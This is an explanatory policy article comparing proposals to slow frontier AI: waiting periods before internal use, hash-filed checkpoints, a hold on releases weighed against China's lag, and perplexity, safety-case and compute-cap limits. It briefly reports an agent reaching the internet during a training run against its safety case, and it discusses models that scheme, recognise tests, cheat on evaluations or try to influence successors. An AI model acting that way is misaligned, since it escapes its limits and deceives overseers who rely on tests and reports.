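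| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The 37 days in the table are less than half of Häggström's 84. Gould and Bostock explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The later milestones are delayed more because more models have to wait before AI reaches them.

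Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, much less than the 14-day waiting period would. The pretraining delay happens once, while Lifland assumes that Anthropic applies the 14-day wait to its models throughout the period of rapid progress. Research also continues during the pretraining delay, so the developer has better methods by the time the run starts. The waiting period slows that research by keeping the best research tool out of use.

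Repetition may explain much of the difference. If Anthropic delayed six successive pretraining runs by six weeks each, and the effects added up, dangerous capabilities would arrive 12 to 18 days later. The 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about as much. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but it suggests that a single six-week delay is small by this standard. Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, though, and an estimate of when capabilities arrive doesn't include those gains.

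Lifland describes his assumptions for the longer wait as generous. The wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A law with a high threshold would have less effect. The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same project's model, so they don't independently confirm his.

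The size of the delay also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the newest model speeds research up only slightly, withholding it causes little delay, and the loop that Amodei fears is also weaker. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was very uncertain.

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would gain less time than that. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining one year would take a wait of about 174 days, and gaining two would take almost a year. The AI Futures Project has suggested a rule that only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research. At the same ratio, nine months would delay superintelligence by about a year and a half,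 but that estimate is unreliable because nine months is far longer than the waits Gould and Bostock tested.

Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives a company practice with the technique. A developer that has never kept its best model out of its own research doesn't know which teams will need exceptions or how to enforce the rule. It can learn both from a two-week wait with relatively little disruption.

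### A clock that starts with a fingerprint

Amodei's 14-day period begins when training ends. That date is vague, because developers keep adjusting a model after its main training, and Anthropic alone decides when a model is finished. About three weeks before Amodei's essay, Anna Wang (2026) proposed a more exact starting point in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. She stressed that the views were her own, not her employer's.

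Her proposal applies to each checkpoint of a model:

1. The developer saves a checkpoint and computes its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. It files the hash with an outside auditor, which starts the clock.
3. For a set number of calendar days, it may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After that, it may use the checkpoint internally for other purposes.

A hash lets the auditor identify a model without seeing it. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the developer gives away no secrets. Changing even one weight produces a hash that no longer matches, so the developer can't file one model and later use another in its place.

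Under Wang's proposal, a legislature would initially set the wait at 10 days and could raise it to 90. She expects longer waits to become necessary because some faults of more capable models take longer to find, such as problems with memory, very long tasks, or many agents working together. Her waiting period covers all internal use except safety testing, so a company couldn't have the new model write code for its products, whereas Amodei's covers only research on future models.

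The wait applies to a family of models once any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability threshold exempts harmless small models. If a developer claims a model isn't covered and later finds that it is, the developer faces a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify.

In an emergency, the auditor can let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. Wang gives the example of a developer that has just trained a patched model that could counter a harmful model already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

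Training can continue during the wait. Wang considered blocking work on the next checkpoint too, but decided against it because developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because ideas for better training would pile up. The second reason is the catch-up argument from the debate over the 2023 letter, applied to a delay of days.

### Ways around the wait

A developer under competitive pressure would look for ways to benefit from a new model early. The exact fingerprint blocks the most obvious method, which is to file an unfinished version and then use the finished one. But if testers find a fault on day nine and an honest developer corrects it by further training, the weights change and the clock starts again. A company could therefore be tempted to leave a minor fault alone, or to cover it with a filter outside the model. Wang notes that the clock could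 instead start with a checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one. That would encourage repairs, but developers and auditors would argue about what counts as similar.

Developers save checkpoints frequently, so a company could also file one every day. After the first waiting period, a new model would become eligible each day. The wait would still slow research, so this isn't much of a loophole. But nobody could test 60 checkpoints at once, so most would go through the waiting period untested unless the rule required testers to examine a model before anyone used it.

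The capability threshold leaves more room for avoiding the rule. Suppose "substantially more capable" means five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer could build a model that is 4.9 points better, use it immediately because the rule doesn't cover it, and file its hash anyway. After 60 days the model would have completed a wait and become the new baseline, and the developer could advance another 4.9 points. It could gain almost 30 points a year this way, about twice the current pace of the frontier, without delaying its research. The rule could prevent this by counting only waits during which nobody used the model. Even then, a single score is too imprecise to show reliably whether a model crossed the five-point threshold.

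A developer could also present research as something the rule permits. Wang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint as internal use, but some reinforcement learning tasks could be real AI research problems, and the company would keep the solutions. A safety test of how well a model designs experiments would also produce usable experiments. To prevent this, the auditor would need to see what the model worked on and make sure nobody used the results until the wait was over.

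Better tools, longer reasoning time or more copies working together can make an old model much more capable without changing its weights, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6. The fingerprint stays the same, so no new wait begins.

Anthropic's 14-day rule leaves even more to the company's discretion, because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to improve safety. The second judgment is hard even for an honest company, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but he doesn't commit to having anyone check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model.

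The embedded evaluators he proposes would be well suited to do this because they could compare the models running on a company's chips with the fingerprints on file, which an auditor who only receives hashes can't do. But Mowshowitz writes that AI companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-level access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* proposed a simpler rule in November that would let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could see whether a model was public, and companies would have a reason to close the gap between their internal and public models. Brinton puts Anthropic's average gap between late February and late September at about five points on the company's internal index. The rule would also avoid most of the revenue loss from late releases.

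But it could push companies to release models before their safeguards against misuse were ready. It also needs a definition of a released model, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. If releasing Fable counts as releasing Mythos, Anthropic's staff could keep using capabilities that the public can't use. If it doesn't, Anthropic would have to do its research with a model that limits help with building frontier models.

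### Objections from the industry

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Anthropic that takes its title from his verdict, summarizes his argument. He thinks Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but ignores how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects established companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

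His worry about officials applies mainly to the parts of Amodei's plan that rely on their judgment. Amodei wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training, and he would let an agency lengthen the waiting period substantially. A fixed 60-day wait gives officials much less discretion than the open-ended order that took Fable 5 off the market, though they would still decide which models must wait.

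Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a wait of up to 90 days, while a smaller lab would face the same costs with a fraction of the money. This is a fair criticism of the tests and evaluators, but the waiting period might instead favor smaller labs. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, a lab that is catching up would not have to wait and could use the leaders' public models in its research. It would have to wait too if the law also covered models that match the frontier.

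The post also contrasts the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and it would have to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period. Tech Trenches concludes that the draft is the better guide to what Anthropic wants from Congress. But the company may have changed its position, since one of its policy staff said within days of the leak that it would revise part of the draft.

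Others pointed out that Google was not slowing down. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on November 18. If only Anthropic waits, Google's research continues at full speed and Anthropic's falls slightly behind. This is the usual argument for a law, and Amodei accepts it, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

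### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei published the essay, according to The Straits Times. They had first sold at $83 on November 19. The rise could be a sign that investors don't mind safety delays, or even like them.

The share price shows at most that investors didn't see the announcement as a disaster. It can't show what the pretraining delay costs, because Anthropic had disclosed that delay in its prospectus five weeks earlier, before its shares began trading. The new information in the essay was mainly the 14-day wait, the hold on releases and the call for a law. Investors might have welcomed the law as a way to slow Anthropic's competitors.

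Other causes could also explain the rise. MSCI, a company whose stock indexes many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so those funds had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise suspicious of Anthropic's motives, therefore does not attribute any specific part of the gain to the essay.

The shares were also moving a lot without any essay. The 8% rise to $98.85 started from about $91.50. The shares had dipped below $83 only the week before, so they must already have gained at least 10% in a few days.

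## A six-month hold on American releases and China's position

A US law could make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wait the same amount of time before releasing a model, but it would not bind developers in China. Many opponents of slowing down therefore argue that an American delay would give Chinese companies the lead. How much a delay would help those companies depends on what it stops, because Chinese developers learn a lot from the models that American companies release.

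### The case against a one-sided delay

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts," according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Greek news site Reporter.gr reports that when the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks called it worrying and warned that too much bureaucracy could make the US lose its lead.

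If the US is six to nine months ahead of China and makes no progress for six months while China continues to advance, the US lead shrinks to between zero and three months.

The objection is strongest when it also concerns safety. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, and Anthropic complains that they release near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. If one of those models matched an American model still on hold, the hold would have kept the American model from American defenders without keeping its abilities from attackers.

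Amodei accepts much of this, although he wants to slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's first essay on the subject, where he writes that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead. If they slowed down more than that, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first, through measures such as export controls on chips.

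Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, the argument can justify postponing a slowdown however large the lead is. But this is a criticism of how people use the argument, and it doesn't show that the current lead is enough.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates of China's lag measure how long ago the best American models reached the level that the best Chinese models have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time China will need to reach today's American level has to be forecast and may be quite different.

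Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 in one edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first American model to score higher in that edition was Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind.

Epoch AI has made this comparison for models since 2023. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of researchers' estimates, and the newsletter ChinaTalk reviewed the evidence in December 2026.

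| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, by index score and public release date | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Downloadable and closed models from any country, on the same index | 4 months on average |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
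| Hindustan Times, October 2026 | Chinese and American models, as researchers judge them | 3 to 6 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models, based mainly on Epoch's work | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure covers only models that anyone can download. It includes American ones such as gpt-oss and leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so it is not an estimate of China's position.

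Release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this.

The gap also varies by field. The ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Mythos Moment* cites a forecast by the think tank IAPS that China will have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by February 2027. That would be ten months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a year after its staff began using it. A co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai expects such a model before the end of 2026.

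The newest reports suggest the gap is growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months. Z.ai has missed its November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. Both accounts come from anonymous sources.

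### What China gains by following

Part of China's progress comes from distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning. Companies that are behind can avoid much of that computation by training on solutions American models have already found. In one study, a small DeepSeek model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test, Hindustan Times reports.

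The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has estimated what this is worth to China. ChinaTalk describes the calculation:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
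3. Distillation gives Chinese developers back about 6.5 months, half of that lead.

ChinaTalk adds the 6.5 months to the observed gap of about seven months and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US. The evidence for the third step is scarce and comes partly from DeepSeek's experiments. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

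ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting," from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. Chinese developers save money in other ways by being second. They can copy methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data and practice tasks a few months after American companies did, for a fraction of the price. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly let ByteDance overtake.

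### A six-month hold, month by month

If American companies held every finished model for six months longer than they do now but continued development, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for each new model they want to learn from. ChinaTalk argues that the balance between the two countries may therefore change little.

In a simple hypothetical example, Chinese developers match each public American model seven months after its release and learn nothing from unreleased ones. The table shows every model's position in months of American progress, where zero is the best American model on the day the hold begins.

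| Months since the hold began | Best American model, unreleased | Best American model, public | Best Chinese model | American lead in public models | American lead including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 13 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 13 |

In the first six months, the public lead falls to one month because no new American models come out while Chinese developers are still learning from the old ones. This seems to support the objection. Then Chinese developers run out of new models to copy. By month 13, the public lead is back at seven months, and the lead including unreleased models has grown to 13 months.

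A government would need patience to keep the hold in place, because the pressure to end it would be greatest just before it began to work. After six months, a public ranking would show China almost level with the United States.

In this example, if China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any help, a hold can't push it further back than that. Each month of a hold beyond about six and a half months therefore reduces the public lead. A 12-month hold would leave a public lead of about one and a half months.

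### When the arithmetic fails

The example assumes that followers learn only from public models. Suppose instead that they depend on releases for a share *q* of what they gain by following, and get the rest while American models are still in development. After the first year or so of a six-month hold,

public lead = 7 − 6 × (1 − *q*)

The lead including unreleased models is always six months longer than the public one:

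| Share that depends on releases | Public lead | Lead including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half | 4 months | 10 months |
| None | 1 month | 7 months |

Nobody has measured this share. Distillation needs access to a model, but ideas can spread through blog posts, conversations and staff who change jobs. The AI Futures Project thinks such secrets leak enough to prevent a large gap in methods between the two countries. Even in the worst row, the US keeps its whole lead in what its companies can build, though it loses most of its lead in what they sell.

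American companies have already made distillation harder, so a hold might add less than it would have a year ago. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Some useful information is also hard to hide. A coding agent's customers, for example, can see the code it writes and the actions it takes, even if the company conceals its reasoning.

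A hold would also have to cover every leading American company. An anonymous source told Reuters (in a report carried by The Business Times) that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to get. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's architecture.

If Moonshot is right, Chinese developers may need less help than ChinaTalk thinks. If they would be only ten months behind on their own, a six-month hold would cut the American lead in public releases to four months. DeepSeek and others have made important discoveries, especially about efficiency, but ChinaTalk doubts that companies with little computing power will find such improvements faster than companies with a lot, since those with more can run more experiments.

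Qian makes a similar case about China's other supposed advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power for AI. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. The chip shortage is hard to fix within a few months, so these advantages matter little for a short delay.

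A company that holds a model for six extra months also has to protect it from theft during that time. If someone stole the weights, a Chinese developer could release the model before American customers could use it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the developer would need many chips to run the model at scale, but it also raises the possibility that tighter chip rules will lead to more attempts at theft.

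### Stopping development costs lead

If American companies stopped development for six months, they would have no stronger unreleased models in reserve. At the end of the six months, China would be about one month behind the best US models, released or not.

The US lead could grow again after the hold, because Chinese developers would have had nothing new to copy during it. But the hold would use up six of the 13 to 14 months by which China would trail if it worked on its own. If China kept up its present pace, a second hold would cut the lead to one or two months, and a third would put China ahead.

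Partial limits cost less. ChinaTalk considered restrictions on computing power, and on using AI to automate AI research, and concluded that they would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times more computing power. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and every doubling counts equally, then

lead from computing power = 3.25 months × log₂(American computing power / Chinese computing power)

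American companies would lose about three months if they gave up half their computing power. The 60-day waiting period that Amodei proposed would set them back slightly more, since it delayed superintelligence by 126 days in Gould and Bostock's results.

The US can also gain time by slowing China down. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power in data centers outside the US. According to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Chinese companies rent about a third of the computing power they can use for frontier training. Each tenth of that rented power the rule stops would set back China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The effect on its models would probably be smaller and would depend on enforcement. According to 80,000 Hours, however, Sacks pushed to loosen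 restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while he was warning that every month counted.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute told critics that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" That was probably true then, since GPT-4 led for almost a year. In 2026, a six-month pause would be about as long as the gap between the best public American and Chinese models.

### Years of slowdown and a deal with China

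ChinaTalk concludes that the US could regulate AI without necessarily waiting for China to agree, while Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks an agreement is probably necessary. They differ mostly over how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Even a 14-month lead would be far too short.

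He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the US tried to slow China down. Pausing before negotiating is risky, because six months of unsuccessful talks would reduce the US lead as much as any other six-month pause. But China has little reason to believe in an American slowdown that hasn't started.

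China Daily, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit," according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at Trivium, thinks Beijing takes the risks of AI seriously but rejects the idea that China's progress is the problem.

Some signs suggest that Beijing might accept limits. Xi Jinping said in a July speech that AI must always remain under human control, according to ChinaTalk's set of scenarios, *China's Mythos Moment*. Reuters reported that month that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Chinese companies also held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

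Those delays applied only to releases, and most of the testing that China now requires concerns political and social content. The kind of agreement Lifland wants would have to limit development inside both countries' companies, which is much harder for the other side to see than a release. Beijing and Washington planned to begin a dialogue on AI in November. Trivium's discussion suggests that a major security incident could change China's policy on downloadable models, but that China might then restrict access without telling other countries what had happened.

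## Conditions instead of dates

A developer can also wait until a condition is met instead of until a fixed date. OpenAI ended its September pause once it judged that it had repaired its systems. In late November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed conditions that would bind the whole industry.

The idea is older than these proposals. Schuett's alternative to the 2023 letter had developers pause only after a model failed a test. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a similar scheme in which other developers pause related work too, so the company that finds a danger doesn't lose its lead. They resume after meeting set safety thresholds. The newer proposals differ mainly in what would be measured and who would decide.

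### Perplexity as a shared measure

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't trained on. If the model gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its error on that token is −ln(*p*). Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of "The sky is" in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*. An untrained model might give "blue" a probability of 0.001%, for an error of 11.5, while a model that gives it 50% has an error of 0.69.

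The average error over many tokens is the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 80%, 50% and 20% at three points in a text. Then

log-perplexity = (0.22 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.84

The perplexity is *e*^0.84, or about 2.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki published log-perplexities that OpenAI had measured on its own internal code. The middle column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

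| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tested on open problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major new abilities |

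Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because models soon solve nearly all the problems. OpenAI has tracked perplexity all along, and new abilities kept appearing as it fell, though nobody knew in advance which abilities would come next. Pachocki fears that AI could make a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

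He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply.

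Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, including its first reasoning models. Pachocki did not specify the "other measurements" that would have to detect such advances.

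Companies' scores are also hard to compare because they test on different data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's scores because its code is private. A shared test text would help, provided every company kept it out of its training data.

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero on real text, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach that score, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability. If he is right and regulators set limits at equal steps in log-perplexity, each step would allow a larger gain in ability than the one before.

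Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute. A developer that learns to train more efficiently can build a stronger model without using more compute, and perplexity would reflect at least part of the gain. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

### An agreement, a law or a trigger

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on Pachocki's idea in a November 30 essay titled "People must remain in control of the future." The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes the essay's two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence surpasses people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. These limits could change as safety techniques improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient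 safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones. But the plan relies on an agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit is, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Until they settle these points, nobody can tell whether a company has kept the agreement.

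In an essay published hours earlier, Amodei proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Under it, the government would have to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials couldn't decide arbitrarily or in secret. According to Diario TI, he welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step toward a common yardstick.

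Some lawmakers reject conditions of this kind. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The ban would be permanent, so a developer couldn't end it by presenting better evidence of safety.

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make a milder proposal for automated AI research. They would first define the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. If companies passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous research. They could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI.

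This trigger would keep current products on sale and let much research continue, so a false alarm would do less harm than one that stopped development. It would also achieve less than stopping development if the danger were real. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and they look for preparations that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be safe.

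### When is a condition met?

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described a limit on risk as its best guess at the ideal regulation. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's work over the coming period. The government would set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each ran that risk, the combined chance of a catastrophe would reach 40% after about 17 months. The project compared its limit with the US standard for aircraft, which allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

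Such a rule would reward anything that lowers risk, including methods that don't slow development. A company that caught its model trying to influence its successor could withdraw that model while other work continued. A company could also choose a less efficient design because it lets people follow the model's reasoning.

The problem is that somebody has to estimate the risk. By December, the project had published a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Lifland writes that disputed judgment calls about blocking models seem unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still let the government block dangerous work, because he thinks relying on the companies' judgment would be worse.

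Even a threshold that looks objective can lead to such disputes. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes stopping development when a model's time horizon at 50% success passes two months, or about 350 hours of full-time work. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours, far below that limit, to more than 270 hours, which could already be past it, depending on how METR counted cheating.

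A high standard of proof is also hard to meet. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that it may be much easier to become 80% confident that a model is safe than to become very confident. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it hides harmful goals while appearing to cooperate. To lower that chance to 0.25%, they need evidence that a safe model would be about 100 times as likely to produce as a scheming one.

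If a safe model always passes a given test and a scheming one passes half the time, one pass only doubles the odds that a model is safe. Passing seven independent tests would multiply those odds by 2^7 = 128. But a scheming model that recognizes one test as a test will probably recognize similar ones, so the results wouldn't be independent.

A safety case can fail after a company has accepted it, as one did at OpenAI. On September 14, Altman disclosed that OpenAI now writes a safety case before every reinforcement learning run likely to make a frontier model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Six days later, an agent reached the internet during a run whose safety case assumed it couldn't.

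A company might also do only enough to satisfy an auditor. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for companies to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and follows a separate one of its own. Auditors would need to know which one guides the company's decisions, though having two doesn't prove bad faith.

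### A cap on research computing power

Because of these problems, the AI Futures Project now prefers to limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. Its August proposal contains one version of this:

- at least 70% of a company's computing power would serve outside customers
- at least 25% would go to safety research, with the code and results published
- the other 5% or less could go to making models more capable

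A company with 100,000 chips could then use 5,000 of them for capabilities research. Auditors inside the company would check how it used its chips, without having to judge how dangerous its models were. The company would keep most of its revenue. The same percentages would apply to all developers, so officials would find it harder to single one out.

Auditors would also have less need to separate safety research from capabilities research, which often overlap. A company could still use its safety allocation to improve its models, but it would have to publish what it learned, so its competitors would benefit for free. The project suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused it, and raising it once the system worked. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. Otherwise, they could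 use their customers' computing power to make training material.

The project admits that a constant percentage causes most of the delay while models are still relatively weak, although extra time would be more valuable near the end, when the risk is higher and AI can help more with safety research. A percentage also allows more research as companies add chips. If a company doubled its total computing power, the amount covered by its 5% would double too.

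The government would therefore have to adjust the percentages as models improved. The project suggests using a capability measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index for this, so some disputes over measurement would remain. But a wrong measurement would affect a company's research budget, not whether it could use a particular model.

### Advantages and costs of a date

A date avoids most of these disputes. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues for slowing frontier releases by calendar time. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, even if its technical details are secret, so outside groups could track the pace without access to the company. Regulators would still need thresholds to decide which releases count.

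This advantage is smaller for internal use, which outsiders can't see. A waiting period for internal use needs something like Wang's filed fingerprints to establish its starting date.

A date is also harder for a company to dispute than a condition. When release depends on a condition, a company with a launch approaching can press evaluators to accept weaker evidence, or decide for itself that the evidence is good enough. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI released Astra without its testers' assurance that it was safe. A longer wait might not have settled whether Astra was safe, but a fixed delay would have prevented OpenAI from releasing it early because of its own confidence in the model.

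The other main argument for dates is that an equal wait leaves officials less room for favoritism. But it also treats careful and careless companies alike, so a developer gains nothing by preparing good safeguards early. With a condition, that developer could release sooner.

Fixed delays are a problem because models need different amounts of testing. A 30-day wait wastes 25 days if a model needs only five, and a model that needs 60 comes into use a month too soon. More time alone would not have made GPT-6.1 Astra ready, because its behavior needed further training. A delay that seems reasonable when a law passes may also be wrong a year later, because more capable models may take longer to test or automation may have made testing faster.

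### Deadlines for drug reviews

Drug regulation offers some evidence on how review deadlines affect the quality of decisions. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return reviews new drugs to deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the results in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine.

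The researchers found that FDA drug approvals bunched up shortly before the review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious safety warning. The researchers suspected that reviewers had hurried to finish.

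Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff objected in a letter to the journal that the study's data contained errors, and found no significant link after correcting them. The authors replied with a new analysis and maintained that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems. The study suggests an effect but doesn't establish its size.

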